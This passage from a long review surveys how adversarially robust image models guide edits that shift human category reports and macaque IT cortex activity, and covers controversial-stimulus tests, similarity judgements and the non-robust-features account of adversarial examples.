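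Using the edited pictures for teaching could do harm even without bad intent. The skin lesion collection consists mostly of pictures of pale skin, and melanoma tends to look different on darker skin. Talbot and colleagues warn that raising the logit for "melanoma" could push every picture towards its appearance on pale skin and pass that bias on to the learner. The training effect carries over to unaltered pictures, so the bias would too, and a doctor could take it into the clinic. The researchers want this investigated before anyone uses the method in medical education.

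A more speculative proposal uses edits that viewers would hardly notice. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), researchers used a robust model to guide nearly imperceptible edits that strongly changed activity in the visual cortex of monkeys. They suggest that augmented-reality glasses or ordinary screens might one day deliver such edits to people, to alter brain states for their benefit without disturbing what they see. Because people would hardly notice the edits, misuse would be hard to detect. Large practical obstacles remain. The program typically took 5,000 steps to compute an edit and relied on a model fitted to recordings from electrodes in each animal's brain. The study also did not test whether the edits changed what the monkeys perceived or did.

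## Recordings from visual and auditory cortex

Before a person reports an image's category, several areas of visual cortex process the image and the person chooses a label. An edit could change the report at any of these steps, including the choice of label, where the person may be guessing among nine options. Recordings from neurons can establish whether edits from robust models change the visual signal itself. Most of the relevant recordings come from macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the primate visual pathway for recognising objects.

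In *Adversarially trained neural representations are already as robust as biological neural representations* (2022), Guo, Lee and colleagues used a network to find small pixel changes that strongly altered the activity of chosen IT neurons in monkeys. The neurons were about as sensitive to such changes as the units of a robust model. This might be surprising, because a person who looks at the altered panda still reports a panda, which could suggest that IT neurons are far more stable than any network.

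Sensitivity means the largest change in response that any perturbation up to a fixed size can cause. The measured sensitivity of neurons is a lower bound, like the disruption rates for people, because researchers have to search for the perturbation with a model's gradient. IT neurons could therefore be less stable than robust models.

### Record, fit overnight, test

In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues tested whether an experimenter can choose how neurons react to a small image edit, not just make them react strongly. They tried to push the joint activity of about ten recording sites in a direction fixed in advance, with as little other change as possible. They ran six two-day experiments in three monkeys.

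On the first day, the monkey kept its eyes on a small dot while photographs appeared for 100 milliseconds each, separated by 100 milliseconds of grey. It saw more than 10,000 ImageNet photographs, twice each. Implanted grids of 96 electrodes recorded spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons fire. Each electrode usually records several neurons at once, so the researchers refer to sites rather than neurons. A site's response was its average spike rate between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the photograph appeared.

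Overnight, the team fitted a model to predict each site's responses from a weighted sum of the units in one late layer of a ResNet-50 with a training budget of 2. On 1,000 photographs not used for fitting, the models' average accuracy was between 0.65 and 0.79 (1 is perfect) after correction for noise in the recordings.

The fitted model then served as the guide. Let f(x) be the list of predicted responses at the n sites, and let û be the target direction, a list of n numbers with length 1. A perturbation δ shifts the predicted responses by

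Δ = f(x + δ) − f(x)

The part of this shift along the target direction is the intended effect, and whatever remains is the side effect:

intended effect = Δ · û

side effect = ‖Δ − (Δ · û)û‖₂ / √(n − 1)

If the goal is to raise activity at one site without changing the others, û has a 1 for that site and zeros elsewhere. The intended effect is the change at that site, and the side effect is the root-mean-square change at the others. The researchers used a version of projected gradient descent to search for the perturbation with the largest intended effect whose predicted side effect stayed under a set limit. Although this objective did not limit the change to the pixels, the edits looked nearly imperceptible to the researchers.

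After applying a transformation that removed correlations between sites, the team measured all shifts in units of σ, the standard deviation of normal activity across about 50 natural photographs. A span of 4σ covers roughly the range from the weakest to the strongest normal response. On the second day, the monkey saw new photographs with and without perturbations, in random order and typically 40 times each.

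### How far the activity moved

In one experiment, the team recorded seven sites and targeted three of them one at a time, using 50 photographs.

| Target site | Responses to unaltered photographs (spikes per second) | Average response to perturbed photographs | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 54 to 294 | 514 | 5.4σ |
| Site 2 | 78 to 223 | 252 | 3.8σ |
| Site 3 | 27 to 164 | 152 | 3.5σ |

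At the first site, the perturbed photographs produced far more activity on average than any of the unaltered ones. At the third, the average response to perturbed photographs was just below the strongest response to an unaltered one. Activity at sites the program was not targeting typically changed little.

The harder goal was to raise activity at a chosen combination of sites together. Across four experiments with ten such directions each, the typical shift along the intended direction was 2.7σ. For single images, this was 153% larger than the side effect, which was about 1.1σ. When the team averaged the shifts over many images before comparing them, the intended effect was 393% larger than the side effect. Averaging helps because the side effects point in different directions for different photographs and partly cancel. A brain area that pools IT activity over a second or two might therefore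 receive a cleaner signal than one that responds to each glance.

Dividing by √(n − 1) makes the reported side effect smaller than the total unintended change. With ten sites, the divisor is 3, so the total unintended change for a single image was about 3.2σ, slightly more than the intended 2.7σ. The overall change in activity was therefore roughly 50 degrees off the target direction. The team's measure compares the change in the target direction with the average change in the other nine, and by that standard the control was good. It was much less precise at putting the whole population into a chosen state.

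The average shift of 2.7σ is also probably larger than an arbitrary direction would allow, because the team mostly tested directions that the model rated as easy. In three of the four experiments, they tested the eight directions rated easiest and the two rated hardest. In the fourth, they sampled evenly from the model's ranking.

The model overpredicted the effect. It had forecast average shifts of about 4σ to 10σ, depending on the direction, and side effects of no more than 0.5σ. But it ranked the directions largely correctly, so it was better at predicting which changes would be easy than how large they would be. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues give three possible reasons. Each monkey may have peculiarities that no general model captures, the network may model IT cortex inaccurately in general, or the overnight fit may have matched the network's units to the recording sites poorly.

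They examined the last possibility with a simulated monkey whose neurons were units taken from the network, so the network was by construction an exact model of them. Even when the fit used as much data as all of ImageNet, the ratio of intended to side effects was five times lower than the model predicted. An imperfect fit alone can therefore cause a large overprediction. The simulation does not show how much of the gap in real monkeys is due to this.

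The model predicted that edits would have to be tailored to each photograph, since no fixed pattern added to every picture would produce a net shift in a chosen direction. It also predicted that seven Photoshop enhancement filters would have weak and poorly aimed effects. The team did not test either prediction on monkeys, but the second fits the experiments on people, in which ordinary enhancement programs did not make animals easier to name.

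A final experiment imitated natural viewing. The team cropped each of twelve smartphone photographs into eight pieces and showed the pieces in sequence, about 180 milliseconds each, as if the monkeys were looking around the scene. The goal was to draw the MIT logo in neural activity, as eleven successive patterns across six sites, and the logo was recognisable in the recordings. Shifts were typically 2.9σ, not significantly different from the 3.2σ under the usual laboratory conditions. However, the monkeys were still staring at a dot, and the program had computed every edit in advance.

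### Equal prediction, unequal control

Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues used only a robust model as their guide, so they could not tell whether adversarial training mattered. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, compared a robust ResNet-50 with a standard one. Researchers usually rank models of visual cortex by fitting each network to recorded responses and measuring how well it predicts responses to new photographs. Prince, Wang and colleagues had noticed that hundreds of networks with very different designs and training now score within 0.1 of each other in correlation on this test. Either the networks have all learned much the same features, or the test cannot detect the differences.

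The team recorded from face patches, regions of IT cortex that respond strongly to faces, in two macaques. They fitted both networks to each site's responses to 800 natural photographs. At many sites, the two models predicted responses to photographs not used in the fitting almost equally well, so by the usual standard there was no reason to prefer either.

They then used each model to edit ten photographs by feature accentuation, which changes a photograph along the fitted model's gradient until the predicted response reaches a specified level. Each photograph gave a series of eleven pictures, some meant to suppress the site and others to excite it. A monkey saw both models' series the next day. If a model's features drive the site, the site's firing should rise step by step along the series.

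| Average correlation between intended and recorded response | Robust ResNet-50 | Standard ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| First monkey | 0.855 | 0.470 |
| Second monkey | 0.711 | 0.308 |

The robust model gave much better control in both animals, although each average covers only five sites, and in the first monkey the team picked the five that responded most reliably. The standard model's correlation of 0.470 means that its edits moved the neurons in roughly the right order, but with a lot of scatter. Correlation doesn't measure the size of the response, so a model could score highly here and still overpredict every shift, as the one used by Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues did.

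The two sets of edits looked different. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, a related conference abstract by Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), reports that the robust model strengthened whole contours, such as face-like curves, while the standard model mostly changed textures that resembled fur. This comparison was made by eye. Fur could help a model predict responses in a face patch because photographs with fur often contain an animal's face. A model can use that association to predict well even if the neurons do not respond to fur, and the mistake becomes visible only when someone adds fur without adding a face.

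Images designed to make the two models' predictions disagree gave a more direct comparison. Wang (2025), in *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli*, reports that the neurons fired less when the standard model predicted strong activity and the robust model predicted weak activity, and more when the predictions were reversed. Their activity therefore matched the robust model's predictions. Wang concludes that the two models share the features needed for natural photographs, and that the predictive features found only in the standard model are more often spurious.

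Results from two networks and one type of brain region might not generalize, so the group extended the comparison. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes recordings from five macaques and models built on ten networks, including AlexNet, ResNets and vision transformers, some of them adversarially trained. The recordings came from anterior IT cortex or from V3 and V4, two earlier stages of the visual pathway. Apart from AlexNet, most models had similar accuracy on natural photographs. Only the adversarially trained ResNet and vision transformer consistently controlled the neurons as intended, with correlations above 0.8 at some sites.

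This makes it unlikely that the advantage is specific to the ResNet design or to face patches. It also matches the enhancement experiments on people, where an adversarially trained transformer worked about as well as the robust ResNet-50. The target responses extended well outside the range of the data used for fitting. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026), the group's own account of the project, describes eleven target firing rates, some within a neuron's normal range and others far beyond it. Accurate prediction within that range gives little assurance of accuracy outside it.

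Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) report in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* that the edits from the models that failed tended to consist of fine, rapidly varying patterns, which are less effective at driving neurons. They also found that some of these models could still predict which of the other models' images would work. A network can evidently contain the features that matter to a neuron and predict fairly well whether a finished image will work, even though following its own gradient doesn't produce an effective image. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the way regression assigns weights to features that hardly vary among natural photographs.

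The finding helps explain the experiments on people. A standard ResNet-50 labels ordinary photographs well, but edits made with it failed to change people's reports. It may have many of the features people use and still be a poor guide for such edits, because the quickest way to change its answer is to alter features people do not use.

### Models fitted to human brain scans

Researchers cannot normally place grids of electrodes in a healthy person's visual cortex, so most evidence about the human counterpart of IT cortex comes from brain scans. Functional MRI measures neural activity indirectly by tracking blood flow. It divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, each containing a very large number of neurons.

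McNeal and Ratan Murty used existing scans of four people who had each seen the same 1,000 pictures three times. They studied three brain regions, one that responds most strongly to faces, one to bodies and one to scenes. They fitted 14 pre-trained networks and several robust versions of ResNet-50 to the responses, then attacked the fitted models. Nobody saw the attacked pictures in a scanner, so every "response" to a perturbation in this study is a model's prediction. The researchers leave the test on real brains to future experiments.

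The networks again predicted the brain data about equally well but differed sharply on perturbed pictures. In one example, the predicted response of the face region to a photograph of a face was high. A perturbation of ℓ2 size 5 moved the prediction to the opposite end of the scale, while a shuffled version of the same perturbation had almost no effect. Predictions from robust models were much more stable.

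Guo and colleagues found that IT neurons are sensitive to small designed changes, and the nearly imperceptible edits in the study by Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues moved IT activity by several standard deviations. These results weaken McNeal and Ratan Murty's argument that standard models depart from the brain because they are unstable under perturbations too small for people to see. A voxel averages over so many neurons that it may be steadier than a single recording site, but only an experiment can determine by how much. Reacting to invisible changes makes a model wrong about the brain only if the brain does not react to the same changes.

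Their comparison of directions is more informative on this point. For the 50 best voxels in each region, they calculated how each predicted response changes with each pixel value, then found the pixel patterns that change the responses most. These patterns were almost unrelated from one standard model to another. At most one of two such models can be right about which change a brain region is most sensitive to, even though both predict the region's responses to photographs.

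The robust models' patterns overlapped more with one another. This would be expected if adversarial training brought the models closer to the brain, but some of the overlap may arise because they share a design and differ mainly in their training budget. Agreement among models also cannot replace a measurement of the brain.

In a final step, McNeal and Ratan Murty let each perturbation grow until it changed the prediction by a fixed amount. The robust models needed larger changes, and these were meaningful to look at:

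- For the face region, the edits made a picture more or less face-like.
- For the scene region, edits meant to raise the response turned people into parts of the background. Edits meant to lower it blurred or erased the scenery.
- For the body region, the edits emphasised or removed body parts.

Standard models predicted the same change from edits too small to alter how the picture looked. The two kinds of model therefore make different predictions about the same brain region, which researchers could test by showing both sets of pictures to people in a scanner.

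A different method, BrainDiVE, has already passed a test of that kind. It uses a model fitted to brain scans to steer an image generator. In an experiment included in the Vision Sciences Society's *Functional Organization of Visual Pathways 2*, twelve new participants viewed the generated images in a scanner, and the images activated the intended regions more selectively than natural images did. Models fitted to some people's scans can therefore be used to design images that activate the intended regions in other people. But, as in the study by Tausani and colleagues, the image generator keeps the search away from most meaningless patterns, so BrainDiVE's success is weak evidence about whether the underlying model has the right gradients. It does not replace the test of robust models' edits.

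### Auditory cortex

The difference between predicting neural responses and controlling them may also apply to auditory cortex. Researchers fit networks to its responses too, and a network could predict responses to natural sounds through associations that do not hold in synthetic ones. Feather and colleagues' work gives some reason to suspect this, because the speech metamers they made from standard networks were unrecognisable.

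Metamers, however, show only which differences between sounds a network ignores, while controlling neurons depends on the changes it responds to. A comparable test in auditory cortex would take two networks that predict neural responses to natural sounds equally well, use each to alter a sound in graded steps, and measure whether the neurons' responses change as predicted.

### From neural activity to a category report

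In the control experiments by Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, monkeys had no labels to choose from and earned water for keeping their eyes on a dot, whatever the picture showed. Their neurons' responses cannot have come from guessing among nine buttons, so edits from robust models do change activity within the visual system. This answers part of the objection that forced choices create the effect on people, but only for the general method, because these edits were designed to produce particular patterns of activity and not to suggest categories such as "crab".

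Good evidence connects IT activity with reports. Majaj, Hong and colleagues found in 2015 that simple weighted sums of IT firing rates accurately predict how well people recognise objects. Electrically stimulating high-level visual cortex can also change reports. In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025), researchers used a model to choose where to apply small electric currents in this region, and the currents changed the choices of two monkeys in a recognition task.

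A weighted sum also explains why a large change in activity may not change the report. Suppose that the evidence for "dog" over "crab" is w · r, where r lists the neurons' activity and w their weights. An edit that shifts the activity by Δ changes this evidence by w · Δ, which is zero if Δ is at right angles to w, however large the shift is. With millions of neurons and a limited number of categories, far more directions leave the decision unchanged than alter it. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues suggest a similar reason why their edits were so hard to see, which is that many different states of IT cortex may correspond to nearly the same percept. They also recorded only about ten sites in an area with roughly 10 million neurons, so they could not observe most of w or most of Δ.

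Even a clear signal for a category in inferotemporal (IT) cortex would not prove that the observer sees that category. When each eye receives a different image, people usually see one at a time, and the two alternate every few seconds. The Transmitter's *Cortical activity toggles between seen, unseen images* (2026) describes recordings from macaques and people during this alternation, called binocular rivalry. While the perceived image stayed the same, neurons in IT and prefrontal cortex switched between representing the seen and the unseen image about every 60 milliseconds. If a dog photograph edited towards "crab" produced a crab-like signal in IT cortex, the observer might still see only a dog. The comparison is limited because two complete images compete in rivalry, whereas both eyes receive the same edited photograph.

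A stronger test would record activity in inferior temporal (IT) cortex while a monkey chooses which animal each edited picture shows. If the monkey chooses "crab" on only some trials with a picture edited towards "crab", the IT activity on each trial should help to predict its choice. The same pictures perturbed using a standard (non-robust) network would be the control. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues list measurements of perception, including behavioural reports, among the next steps for their method.

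## Images on which robust models disagree

Most of the evidence so far compares robust models with standard ones, and the robust models usually match people better. They could still be far from people, because standard models match people poorly. A harder test compares two robust models with each other. If both classified pictures as people do, they would agree, so a picture that one confidently labels a frog and the other a container ship shows that at least one departs from human judgement.

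Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) introduced this kind of test in *Controversial stimuli*. A controversial image is optimised so that two models confidently assign it different categories. Researchers then ask people what it shows, and any answer counts against at least one of the models. This means they don't have to assume the correct label in advance, as an ordinary adversarial attack does, usually by supposing that people's answer stays the same within the pixel budget.

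Ordinary photographs are much less useful for telling models apart, because good classifiers mostly agree on them, sometimes for the wrong reasons. Golan and colleagues give the example of a network that separates pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image, since owners tend to photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. Such a network would label most photographs as people do without using any feature of the animals.

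### Digits and small photographs

To make an image that model A labels a and model B labels b, Golan and colleagues maximised the smallest of four numbers:

min { p_A(a), 1 − p_A(b), p_B(b), 1 − p_B(a) }

Here p_A(a) is the probability that model A gives to category a. The score is high only if each model gives a high probability to its own target and a low probability to the other's. The program started from random noise and followed the gradient of this score, so any shape that people recognised in the result had to come from the models.

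In one experiment, 30 people judged images made with nine classifiers of handwritten digits. In another, 60 people judged images made with seven classifiers of small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. People rated how likely each of the ten categories was to be present in each image, and the researchers correlated these ratings with each model's.

Images designed to make two standard models disagree generally looked meaningless to people. When one model was robust and the other standard, people tended to agree with the robust one. But when both were robust, people often could not recognise anything in the images, as Reznik and colleagues note in their summary of the study.

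In the experiment with small photographs, the two robust models predicted people's ratings better than the standard networks did across the photographs and controversial images combined. Only a hybrid model, trained both to classify pictures and to estimate how realistic they are, did better than the robust models. On unaltered photographs alone, a standard network predicted the ratings best, so the ranking depended heavily on the choice of test images. No model in either experiment predicted people's responses as well as other people's responses did.

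The ratings for the small photographs may overstate how much people saw. In pilot runs, some participants gave zero to every image that did not look natural. According to the supplement to the preprint *Controversial stimuli* (2019), the researchers then told participants that every image contained hints of at least one category and offered a bonus for detecting objects that were hard to recognise.

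Reznik and colleagues also cite a recent study of hearing by Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere, who used sounds on which robust and standard models make different predictions. They found that robust models predict responses across human auditory cortex substantially better.

The meaningless images are harder to interpret. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models of the Brain?*, Kriegeskorte treats such a case as a weakness of both models and concludes that researchers need a new one. Reznik and colleagues agree that it exposes a discrepancy but consider it an indirect test of category boundaries. A classifier trained to tell frogs from ships has not necessarily learned to tell either from a pattern that shows no object. A fairer test would use pictures in which people see something.

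### Searching the inputs of an image generator

In November 2026, Reznik and colleagues reported such a test. They searched for controversial images among the pictures that BigGAN can produce. BigGAN is a network trained on ImageNet to generate a picture from 128 random numbers and a category. Nearly all of its outputs contain something like an object, so the search could not end in the noise patterns that had made earlier images unrecognisable.

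Suppose one classifier should answer "frog" and the other "container ship". The program gives the generator a mixture of these two categories, with every other category set to zero. It then searches over 130 numbers: the 128 random ones and two that control the mixture. In each round, it does the following:

- It draws 22 candidate lists of numbers and generates a picture from each.
- It runs both classifiers on every picture and computes −log p₁(frog) − log p₂(ship), which is close to zero only if both classifiers are confident of their targets.
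- It shifts the distribution from which it draws candidates towards the lists with the lowest values.

The search runs for at most 500 rounds. It uses no gradients, so it also works on models whose gradients are misleading, which is known to make a network appear more robust than it is. The program limits how far the 128 numbers can be from those on which BigGAN was trained.

The team chose four classifiers with high accuracy under attack. ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L are convolutional networks, and ViT-B and Swin-L are transformers. The four models form six pairs. The targets came from eight ImageNet categories, four animals (a lion, a golden retriever, a tailed frog and an indigo bird) and four vehicles (a race car, a garbage truck, a military plane and a container ship), which form 56 ordered pairs of different categories. For each pair of models and each pair of categories, the team kept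 the three most controversial images from at least eight searches, or 1,008 images in total (6 × 56 × 3).

Sixty people took part online. Each saw 168 of the images, with no time limit. For each image, they chose between the two target labels and marked their answer as certain, hesitating or guessing. They did not know that the labels were the opposing outputs of two models. Ten people judged each image.

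### The human noise ceiling

People do not always give the same answer, so no model can match every answer. The fair upper limit for a model is the human noise ceiling, which is how well one person's answers can be predicted from other people's.

Reznik and colleagues calculated it as a range. For the lower end, they predicted each person's answer from the majority of the other nine who saw the image. For the upper end, they used the majority of all ten, including that person. If nine people say "frog" and one says "ship", both methods predict "frog" for everyone and are right 90% of the time.

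The two methods differ only when the answers split five to five. If the split is between "frog" and "ship", the other nine answers for anyone who said "frog" are four frogs and five ships, so the lower method wrongly predicts "ship". The same happens for all ten people, so the image scores zero. The upper method counts a tie as half right. Over all 1,008 images, the ceiling was 85.9% by the lower method and 88.1% by the upper, which implies that people were evenly split on only about 4% of the images.

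| Predictor of one person's answer | Images | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four models used in the search | The 504 made with that model | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| Majority of the other nine people | The same sets of 504 | 85.0% to 86.8% |
| Each of the same four models | The 504 made with the other three | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 other robust models | All 1,008 | 67.3% on average |
| One other person | All 1,008 | 81.3% on average |

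The four models matched people's answers about half the time on the images made with them, no better than guessing. People's uncertainty does not explain this. On images where all ten people gave the same answer, the models' scores still ranged from 45.3% to 54.5%. On answers that people marked as certain, the models scored between 48.0% and 52.6%, while the majority of other people scored above 92%.

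A more sensitive measure showed slightly more agreement between the models and people. It ranks the person's answers and the model's by confidence, and gives more weight to agreement on confident answers. A score of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. ConvNeXt-L scored 0.148 and ResNet-101 scored 0.102, both significantly above zero but very low. The two transformers' scores did not differ significantly from zero.

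### What a score of 50% means

Part of this result follows from the experiment's design. Each image was made using two models that favour opposite labels for it, and the person must choose one of those labels, so each answer matches exactly one of the two models. Average agreement across the four models must therefore be 50% whatever people choose, and the four reported scores do average 50.0%.

The models' scores could still have differed from one another. If one model had classified these images as people do, it would have matched people on nearly every image made with it, and the other models would have scored below 50%. Reznik and colleagues confirmed this with a simulation. They treated one model's preferences as the true human preferences, generated answers from 60 artificial participants, and added enough variability to reproduce the real noise ceiling. That model then scored between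 85.5% and 87.9%, depending on which of the four they had chosen. In the real data, no participant's answers favoured any model in this way. Between any two models, the split was at most 58 to 42, and none of the six splits differed significantly from equal.

The simulation rules out that any of the four is a nearly correct model of human categorisation. But a model could score 50% here and still agree with people on most pictures. If each model matched people on 95% of all the pictures BigGAN can make, and each made its mistakes on different pictures, a search for disagreements would find those mistakes, and people would again agree with each model about half the time. The score shows that the four models match people about equally often on these images, but not how often they match people on pictures in general.

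The search succeeded for every pair of models and every pair of categories, on pictures about which people largely agreed, and this is the better evidence of a mismatch. For each image on which all ten people gave the same answer, one of two leading robust models preferred a different label.

### Models left out of the search

When Reznik and colleagues tested each of the four models on images made with the other three, agreement with people rose to between 64.6% and 72.0%. Much of the original mismatch was therefore specific to the models that the search had targeted. This fits the earlier finding that a network's metamers often depend on invariances that other networks don't share.

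The team then tested 17 other robust models from a public ranking, excluding any built on the four used in the search. Their agreement with people ranged from 60.7% to 73.2% and averaged 67.3%, which is 14 percentage points below the 81.3% agreement between two people. Agreement with another person is a more suitable comparison than agreement with a majority vote, which averages out individual quirks and is easier to match. By this standard, a typical robust model's answers would be very unusual for a participant.

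Two of these models agreed with each other 67.2% of the time, almost exactly as often as a model agreed with a person. So the robust models did not share one alternative way of classifying the pictures.

Among the 17 models, robustness, measured as accuracy under a strong attack, ranged from 42.3% to 64.4% but did not correlate significantly with agreement with people. Neither did accuracy on unaltered photographs or network size. A sample of 17 could easily miss a moderate relationship, but a similar comparison of metamers across 25 robust networks also found no significant correlation. Reznik and colleagues conclude that further progress on this robustness benchmark should not by itself be expected to bring models closer to people.

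The comparison with people is still somewhat unfair to the models, because the search selected pictures that are difficult for robust networks, not for people. Some of the 17 models also share their basic design with the four used in the search. Robust models and people would probably agree more on randomly chosen pictures from the generator.

### Why steering can still work

Reznik and colleagues do not dispute that edits from robust models change what people report. They explain both results by noting that adversarial training constrains a model only near natural photographs and does not directly determine where the border between "frog" and "ship" should lie farther out. The generated pictures were not confined to the region near natural photographs. People still classified them consistently, but nothing in the training pushed the models towards the same answers.

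This explanation is reasonable but incomplete. The strongest edits that Gaziv and colleagues tested were also well outside the training range, yet people's reports still followed the model's gradients.

The goals of the two searches probably matter as well. A program that follows a single robust model's gradient can use any feature the model responds to, including features that people also use. A search for controversial images has to push two robust models in opposite directions, so it has to rely on features that the models treat differently. People can generally recognise a network's metamers when other networks can, which suggests that features shared between networks are the most likely to be shared with people. Controversial images would then rely mainly on the features that people are least likely to share.

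One limit of the study is that all its models were trained to resist perturbations with an ℓ∞ norm of at most 4/255. The most effective models for steering people were trained with an ℓ2 limit, and Gaziv and colleagues found that ℓ∞-trained models steered people less well. The older experiments give mixed evidence on whether the norm matters here. On digits, the ℓ2-trained model predicted people's ratings significantly better than the ℓ∞-trained one, but on small photographs both came just behind the hybrid model. A repeat of the study with ℓ2-trained models might therefore find a smaller gap.

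The study also included no standard models, so it cannot show whether robustness helps a model classify as people do, only that robustness is not enough. The earlier experiments on small images suggest that robustness does help.

Another concern is that many of the pictures may be hybrids, because the generator always received a mixture of two categories. Some forms were also ambiguous or hard to describe. As in the experiments with nine labels, people may have picked the better-fitting label without seeing that object. But this does little to explain the models' poor performance, since the team scored them on a choice between the same two labels.

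Finally, the team had only one trained copy of each network. Another copy of Swin-L, trained from different random weights, might have made different mistakes, so the results are weak evidence about which designs are closer to people.

Reznik and colleagues suggest that classifiers with a generative component might do better, because they learn what pictures of each category look like as well as how to tell categories apart. The hybrid model's success on small photographs supports this, but nobody has yet tested the idea with controversial images on ImageNet categories.

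### Judgements of similarity

Robust models have a clear advantage at a different task, predicting which of two pictures people consider more similar to a third. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested networks on this task in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. The network turns each picture into a list of features and chooses the picture whose features are closer to those of the third.

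They started with several versions of CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with captions, and DINO, which learned from pictures alone. They trained each network further to resist ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255, the same limit as for the models that Reznik and colleagues tested. One training method used ImageNet labels. The other only required the network's features for a perturbed picture to stay close to the original network's features for the unperturbed picture. Neither method used human judgements of similarity.

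On NIGHTS, a set of synthetic pictures that differ in properties such as pose, colour and number of objects, the best CLIP network's agreement with people rose from 87.2% to 92.3%. On BAPPS, which contains small patches of photographs distorted in various ways, the same network's agreement rose from 68.2% to 74.1%. All the CLIP networks improved on both sets. DINO gained less on NIGHTS, from 90.2% to 90.9%, but it started higher.

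The second training method taught the network to reproduce its own earlier features, yet the resulting network agreed with people better than the original did. The robust CLIP networks also became less accurate at naming unaltered pictures, so their better similarity judgements did not come from a general gain in ability.

The robust networks' advantage on NIGHTS mostly disappeared once Croce and colleagues trained the networks on human judgements from that set. The standard version of the best CLIP network then reached 95.4%, and its robust versions reached 95.0% and 95.3%. On BAPPS, which this training did not use, the robust versions kept a lead of more than three points. A standard CLIP network evidently contains most of the features needed to judge similarity as people do, but gives them too little weight until it is trained on human judgements.

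These results make it unlikely that ℓ∞ training in general produces networks unlike human vision. They are compatible with the results on controversial images because the tests measure different things. A similarity test compares variations on a reference picture, and nobody selected those pictures to make robust models disagree. A network can rank such variations much as people do and still place the boundary between two categories differently.

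### Images on which people disagree

As with metamers, nobody can run the same search on a person, so any category borders unique to one individual would go undetected. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot rule out such borders.

The closest approach so far fits a separate model to each person. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started with five digit classifiers, none of them adversarially trained. They used an image generator to make digits on which one classifier was undecided or two disagreed, then collected 116,715 answers to 19,943 of these images from 246 people.

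For most of the images, at least 80% of the answers named one or both of the two intended digits. Answers differed for over half of the images, but this exaggerates how much observers disagreed, because each image received only about six answers and a single slip could make them differ.

Predicting each person's answers gives better evidence of stable differences between people. Training the classifiers on everyone's answers raised their accuracy at predicting individual answers by about 20 percentage points. Further training on a single person's answers added about 5 points for that person, and helped for 241 of the 246 people. The gain was largest for the most ambiguous images. In a smaller test with photographs of the nine animal categories that Gaziv and colleagues used, training on everyone's answers added about 4 points and training on individuals' answers added about 2.

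Wei and colleagues then tried to make pairs of people disagree. Eighteen new participants each judged about 500 digits, and the researchers fitted a model to each person's judgments. For every pair, they generated about 180 images that one person's model labelled, say, 4 and the other's labelled 9. The two people split between the two target digits only about 3 percentage points more often than they had on the first round of images, but when they did split, each person chose the digit their own model predicted about 12 points more often. The models therefore captured something about how these people differed, but not enough to control their disagreements reliably.

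*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) applies the same approach to facial expressions. It reports that people also disagree about faces that are ambiguous to networks, and that networks can again be adapted to individuals.

People in these studies differed mostly on images that nearly everyone finds ambiguous, such as a digit halfway between 4 and 9. Reznik and colleagues, however, made images on which people mostly agreed and robust models did not. A search aimed at individuals might still find pictures that one person confidently calls a frog and another a ship, but it would need models that predict each person far better than present ones do.

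## Why edits from robust models work on people

Models trained against worst-case perturbations guided the most effective edits, whether the goal was to change the category people reported, make animals easier to recognise or drive neurons in IT cortex. Standard models label unaltered pictures at least as accurately, so accuracy can't explain why their edits are less effective. The explanation has to lie in the gradient that guides the edits, which depends on the features a network uses and how heavily it weights each one.

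### Useful features that break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that standard models react to some tiny patterns because those patterns predict the category. Training only for accuracy does not favor a dog's ears over a faint pixel pattern that predicts "dog" equally well. Earlier explanations often treated adversarial perturbations as accidents, caused by the huge number of pixel values or by chance patterns in the training pictures.

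In their definition, a feature is any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, there are two conditions a feature can meet:

useful: the average of y · f(x) is above zero

robustly useful: the average of [ the minimum over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] is above zero

A fragile feature, which Ilyas and colleagues call "non-robust", predicts the label on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can make it predict the wrong label by changing the picture within a set limit. Standard training rewards a network for using such features, while adversarial training penalises it.

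To show that fragile features exist, the team used a standard model to perturb each CIFAR-10 training picture towards a randomly chosen category, then relabelled the picture with that category. A person would still see a dog in a picture now labelled "ship". The team then trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered pictures with their true labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. The visible content of the training pictures was almost unrelated to their labels, so the network must have learned mainly from the perturbations.

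A stricter version relabelled the pictures by a fixed rule, so every dog, for example, received the same wrong label. The visible features now consistently indicated the wrong answer, but the new network still got 43.7% right.

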